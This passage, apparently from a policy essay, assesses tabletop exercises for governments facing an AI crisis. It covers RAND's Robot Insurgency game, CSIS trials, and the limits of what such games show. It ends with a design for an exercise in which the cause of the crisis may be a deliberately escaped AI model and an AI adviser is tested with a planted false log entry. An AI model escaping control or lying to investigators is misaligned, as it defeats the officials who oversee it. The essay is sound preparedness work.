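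Curi writes that the planning includes working through worst cases but is mainly about educating members of Congress. The companies know that regulation cannot pass now, and they want to shape the laws that leaders will turn to after a disaster. The plans are poor evidence of when a disaster will come, because the forecasts are anonymous and the companies have an interest in how people see the risk, but they are better evidence of how the companies would behave afterward. A government that runs its own exercise should therefore expect the company on the Friday call to bring a legislative proposal as well as its engineers.

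### How far to trust the results

In a 1996 book chapter, "What Can You Learn from a Game?", Edward Parson considered four uses for simulation games: running experiments, instructing decision-makers, prompting new ideas, and combining what different experts know. According to a blogger's summary, *Parson: What Can You Learn from a Game?* (2007), he found games unsuitable for most experiments because they are hard to repeat under controlled conditions. Smith and colleagues cite the same chapter when they argue that games help people explore a problem whose important factors are still unknown. Both points can be right, because a game may reveal that attribution matters without showing what a real president would do about it.

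Repeating a game helps most with finding issues. If one group in five would raise a given important point, four runs have a 41% chance of missing it, seven have a 21% chance, and ten have an 11% chance.

Exercises are much less useful for comparing policies. Smith and colleagues may give some future players a tool for rapid attribution to test whether it improves their response. Suppose four of five groups with the tool avoid blaming China too early, compared with two of five without it. Even if the tool made no difference, randomly shuffling those ten results would produce a gap at least that large in its favor about 26% of the time. RAND also adjusted the Robot Insurgency scenario slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the four groups did not play identical versions.

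Exercises can follow a stricter design. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran its 2023 crisis games as a randomized trial. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* explains that the players had at least ten years of national security experience and that the organizers varied how much the players knew about a rival's use of AI. This design works for one narrow question at a time.

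Running an exercise more times cannot correct its designers' assumptions. The four-step test for past crises is useful here too, because a lesson from an exercise may depend on a line in the script. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted experts who could work out the agent's motives, partly because the script kept the agent silent. If it had sent messages, they might have asked for a way to detect its lies. But they would have wanted quick attribution under any script in which the culprit was unknown at first.

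The choice of players also affects the results. RAND began with officials whose offices dealt with AI, then added people who had shown an interest in it or whom its AI policy experts recommended. Presidents do not choose their cabinets this way, so RAND's players may have been readier than a real committee to believe that an AI had acted alone. RAND has also worked with people closer to power, in sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France where 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). The crisis in those sessions involved criminals misusing a fictional government-backed model.

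Even when an exercise includes the right people, they may choose differently once the consequences are real. In September 1964, McGeorge Bundy and other senior officials took part in a Pentagon war game about Vietnam. In the game, bombing North Vietnam did not make it give in, but the following February Bundy recommended bombing it.

Exercises have done better at finding shortages. In 2019 American health officials led a series of exercises, called Crimson Contagion, that simulated a flu pandemic beginning in China. A draft report that October found that agencies were unsure who was in charge and that the country could not make enough protective equipment. The pandemic that arrived a few months later was not flu, but it exposed both weaknesses, which the government had not fixed.

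### What defenders say

Girven writes that the goal of RAND's exercises is "not prediction but preparedness". For that goal, it matters little that the scripts are invented, since a government that lacks a secure telephone line in the game also lacks one in reality. Crimson Contagion supports this point. But he also describes the exercises as a growing body of evidence about how people reason under deep uncertainty. To accept that larger claim, we would need some reason to think that players reason as they would in office.

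RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016) describes a State Department employee who played another country's government and became really angry at the United States, her own employer. Her anger shows that she was absorbed in the part, but not that a foreign minister would have made the same decision. The paper also argues that designing a game forces people to state their theory precisely, a benefit that doesn't depend on the players.

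PolicyEd notes that games can also be compelling evidence for officials facing rare events, because they give players a strong sense of experience. This is useful when a minister has ignored written warnings. But an official who has spent an afternoon fighting a rogue AI in a game may think of that game first on the Friday call, much as Carter's advisers thought of the *Pueblo* and Entebbe. Organizers can reduce this risk by giving the same opening several different endings.

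### Running one on the Friday call

An exercise based on the Friday scenario could use RAND's format, with the call as the first turn and Monday morning as the second. Including all five differences at once would make it hard to tell which one caused a given problem. Private knowledge and AI advisers are the best to start with, because the organizers can use a real engineer and a real AI model instead of inventing how they would behave.

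| Difference | How to build it in | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| No playbook | Hand out the guidance that exists, such as the Key Practices, and nothing else | Which decisions players make without any guidance |
| Firms hold the knowledge | Put an AI company's engineer in another room, answering questions by telephone after a delay | Each question, the wait, and whether anyone looks for a second source |
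| Capability changes in days | Change one fact between turns without announcing it | Whether players check it again before relying on it |
| Adversary may be a system | Draw the cause by lot (thieves, confused instructions or a deliberate escape) and tell nobody until the end | Each player's private estimate for each cause, and what changes it |
| Advisers may be AI | Let half the groups use an AI model to summarize the logs, and plant a false entry in them | Whether anyone notices, and how |

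AI systems can also play roles in exercises. For *Artificial Instinct* (2024), George Mason University's National Security Institute gave the same Taiwan Strait crisis to a human committee and to a committee whose members were all played by GPT-4. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of Congress played the US government against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an agent would make a livelier opponent than a script, but it imitates a state, so its moves would not show how an escaped model behaves.

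The organizers should take a few other steps whichever differences they choose:

1. Before the game, write down the lesson under test and the result that would count against it.
2. Ask each player for a written recommendation before the discussion starts and another at the end. Otherwise the notes will mostly reflect whoever spoke first.
3. Note every past crisis that a player mentions and what the player concludes from it. These are the comparisons officials would probably reach for in a real emergency.
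4. List every legal power, contact and piece of equipment that players assumed they had, and check on the next working day whether it exists.
5. Give each gap to a named official with a deadline, then run the game again with new players and one change.

The fourth step can begin without players. Someone could call two foreign cloud companies at 4 p.m. on a Friday and time how long it takes to reach a person who can suspend a machine.
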